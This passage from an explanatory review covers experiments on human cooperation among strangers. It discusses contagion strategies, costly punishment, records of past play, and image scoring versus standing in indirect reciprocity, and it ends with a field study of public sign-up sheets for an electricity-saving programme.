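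But people differed widely around this average. In Camera and Casari's experiment, about 40% of the changes in the number of cooperators from one period to the next could not have happened if everybody had followed the contagion strategy. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2012), in *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies*, looked at subjects individually and found that only about a quarter behaved consistently with contagion. Some systematically cooperated and others defected. Subjects also did not get better at coordinating on cooperation as they gained experience, whereas cooperation rates rose in the earlier experiment.

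Duffy and Xie's subjects followed contagion less closely than their overall compliance rates suggest. In the two sessions with six humans among the 12 players, humans did what the strategy prescribes in 76% and 86% of rounds. This measure counts defecting after any defection, including one's own, as compliance. Someone who always defected would break the rule only in the first round of each game and so would score 77% and 82% in these sessions. When subjects had not yet seen a defection, and contagion required them to cooperate, they did so only 11% and 38% of the time.

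People also fail to make the threat as strong as they could. In another version of their experiment, Camera and Casari showed subjects every action in the group of four, without names. If everyone defected as soon as anyone cheated, cooperation would be possible with δ as low as 0.25, compared with 0.44 when players see only their own matches. But subjects reacted strongly to defections against themselves and much less to defections against others. They cooperated 58.6% of the time, no more than when they saw only their own matches.

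Camera and Casari suggest that people dislike punishing the innocent. In a third version of their experiment, players could punish their partner alone, by paying 5 points after a match to take 10 points from the partner. Of the cooperators who met a defector, 58% paid, although Camera and Casari argue that no selfish player would, because the payment brings no later benefit. Cooperation rose to 74.2%.

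These fines seem to have worked partly by replacing contagion. Cooperators who had fined a defector cooperated in the next period 76% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had not. Part of this difference may be because people who were more committed to cooperating were also more willing to fine others. Defectors changed less, cooperating in the next period 35% of the time after a fine and 24% of the time otherwise. The fines also used up much of the benefit. With fines, groups achieved 65% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with just under 60% without them.

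### Showing a partner's past

Records of past play would let people punish defectors without harming everyone else. Duffy and Ochs gave some of their groups of 14 a very short record before each round. One version showed the partner's last action. The other showed the average payoff in the partner's last match, which was 20 points after mutual cooperation, 10 after mutual defection and 15 if only one player had defected. Players who saw a 15 couldn't tell from it whether their partner was the one who had defected.

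| What subjects saw about a new partner | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5% |
| Last action | 17.3% |
| Average payoff in last match | 17.6% |

Both rates are far below the 54.9% among fixed partners, and only the increase with payoff information was statistically significant. One possible reason, from the theory of records, is that a record of a partner's own actions can't support cooperation in a strict equilibrium when g = ℓ, as in this game. Seeing just one action also makes it hard to tell a habitual cheat from someone who has just punished a cheat.

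In 2000, Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis tested other records in groups of 10 to 14 people, who could take a safe payment instead of playing. According to Duffy and Ochs, the record subjects saw strongly affected how much they cooperated at first, but cooperation declined with experience with every record.

Records were no more effective when players had to pay for them. Camera and Casari later let anonymous players buy information about a partner's past or pay to create a public record of it. Players used both options but cooperated no more than groups without them. A record mainly confirms people's doubts if few of them expect the others to cooperate.

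Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2015), in *Money and the Scale of Cooperation*, let subjects choose between a partnership and a larger group of strangers in which cooperation was worth more. Although cooperation was possible in theory without money, subjects were reluctant to join the larger groups, and those who joined without a working monetary system ended up worse off than partners because cooperation collapsed. Larger groups succeeded only when their members began to exchange tokens for help. Earning a token is a reason to help that doesn't depend on anyone punishing cheats, provided that others will accept the token later.

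Biologists usually test records in the one-sided donation game. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski with eight groups of ten Swiss students. A donor could give up 2 francs so that the recipient received 4. Before choosing, the donor saw all the recipient's earlier decisions as a donor. The students played under pseudonyms and knew that the person they helped would never be able to help them back. Donors gave more often to recipients who had helped others.

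Seinen and Schram found in 2006 that many donors took account of the recipient's record, which is evidence of indirect reciprocity. But many were also influenced by their own record, which improves when they help. Some of the help in such experiments is therefore meant to build the donor's reputation rather than to reward the recipient.

### Whether people consider the context

Under standing, but not under image scoring, a donor can refuse to help someone with a bad reputation without harming their own. People can judge donors by standing only if they know how the recipient had behaved before.

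Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels tested in 2005 how information about a partner's past behavior affects giving. In each round, one player chose between a large payoff for the partner and a small payoff for themselves. The number of rounds was fixed, so purely selfish players would always have kept the money. When giving was expensive, players gave more if they could see what the partner had last done. Whether giving was cheap or expensive, they gave even more if they could also see how the person the partner had helped or refused had behaved before that.

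In 2001, Milinski and colleagues found less support for standing. They secretly instructed one player in each group to refuse to help anyone, and the other players' behaviour fitted image scoring better than standing. According to the review *Helping in humans and other animals*, early evidence suggested that rules such as standing were too complex for people to use, but later evidence shows that people can take context into account.

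In an experiment by Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), donors could ask for the context of a recipient's earlier decision to help or refuse. They often did, especially when the recipient had refused. They tended to help recipients who had refused selfish people, and to withhold help from those who had refused helpful people. But many subjects ignored the context and considered only whether the recipient had helped.

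This mixture matters because a donor can't choose who will judge them. Suppose that a share s of later donors follow standing and the rest follow image scoring. Everyone approves of a donor who helps a bad recipient, but only the share s approve of one who refuses. Refusing saves c and loses (1 − s)b in later help, so it is worthwhile only if

s > 1 − c/b.

With Wedekind and Milinski's stakes, b is twice c, so more than half of the later donors must take the context into account. With b = 3c, two-thirds must. If fewer did, self-interested donors would help known defectors to protect their own records.

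People's judgments of such refusals also fall between the two rules. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* reports three experiments in which people recruited online in Japan judged imaginary donors. In the first, 200 participants rated donors who helped or refused a good or bad recipient. People did not clearly approve or disapprove of refusing a bad recipient.

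If a neutral judgment leaves the donor's reputation unchanged, it helps cooperation, because a good donor stays good, as under the leading eight. But if it means that half of the observers approve and half disapprove, it produces the kind of disagreement that undermines private reputations. We can't tell from ratings of imaginary donors which of these would happen in a real group.

### Personal experience and reputation together

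Outside the laboratory, people often know both how someone treated them and how that person treated others. In a fourth version of their experiment, Camera and Casari gave subjects both kinds of information by showing them the name and complete history of everyone in their group of four. Cooperation rose to 81.5%, the highest rate in any version, and about 38% of groups cooperated more than 98% of the time.

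Camera and Casari's analysis of how subjects behaved points to bilateral reciprocity. Subjects defected on people who had previously cheated them and largely ignored how those people had treated others. They used the names far more than the rest of the record. Camera and Casari nevertheless see their results as evidence for the value of institutions that track reputations, such as credit histories. Since names and histories appeared together, the experiment can't show whether names alone would have been enough.

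The players in this experiment could sustain cooperation without third parties punishing cheaters. Among four players, bilateral punishment can be enough when δ, the chance of another round, is at least 0.5, and here it was 0.95. With the same payoffs and the same δ, it would still be enough in a group of 58. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer to punish only those who cheated them when that is sufficient. It doesn't show what they would do in a community where each pair seldom meets and where, in theory, cooperation requires third parties to punish cheaters too.

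In 2013, Molleman, van den Broek and Egas compared personal experience with reputation more directly. Donors in a repeated helping game could pay a small amount to learn how a recipient had treated them before and how the recipient had treated others. Both affected donors' decisions, but personal experience had the larger effect, and most donors followed it when the two conflicted. Donors were also less forgiving when a recipient had refused to help them than when the recipient had refused someone else. If one kind of information was favourable, the other had only a weak effect.

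In Pal and colleagues' summary of the experimental evidence, people often combine their own experience of a partner with other people's. Combining the two never makes cooperation easier to sustain in Schmid and colleagues' model, but people may have good reasons to do so and to give their own experience extra weight. They usually know more about why a partner refused them than about why the partner refused someone else, and a partner who treats others badly may still treat them well.

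The preference for personal experience over reports from others weakens community enforcement. Someone who cheats strangers but treats regular partners well will keep those partners and may never meet the strangers again. Reputation can deter such a person only if people who have had no trouble with them are willing to act on what others report.

### Names on a sign-up sheet

Yoeli and colleagues (2013) studied the question outside the laboratory, working with an electricity company that was recruiting volunteers for a programme to prevent blackouts. Participants let the company reduce their use of air conditioning when demand was very high. Everyone benefits from a more reliable supply, whether or not they take part, so each household would rather leave the inconvenience to others.

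The researchers posted sign-up sheets in shared areas of residential buildings. Some sheets asked for residents' names and apartment numbers, so that neighbours could see who volunteered. Others asked only for a code. The study included 2,413 people, and about three times as many signed up when their names would be visible. The effect was more than four times that of the $25 payment the company previously offered. It was also stronger where neighbours were more likely to run into each other or to stay for a long time, which suggests that people were considering what their neighbours would think of them.

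*Helping in humans and other animals* argues that a key field study of indirect reciprocity showed a concern for reputation but not the voluntary rewards from others that the theory depends on. Community enforcement requires neighbours to treat volunteers better than people who don't volunteer, and the study did not measure how neighbours treated anyone afterwards. Residents may have expected such rewards and been wrong, or they may have just wanted to look good.

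Even if neighbours did shun people who hadn't signed up, it would be hard to call this third-party punishment. A blackout affects the whole neighbourhood, so the people doing the shunning would themselves have been let down. To isolate third-party enforcement, a field study would have to follow people who had harmed one particular person and observe whether others who had lost nothing treated them worse.
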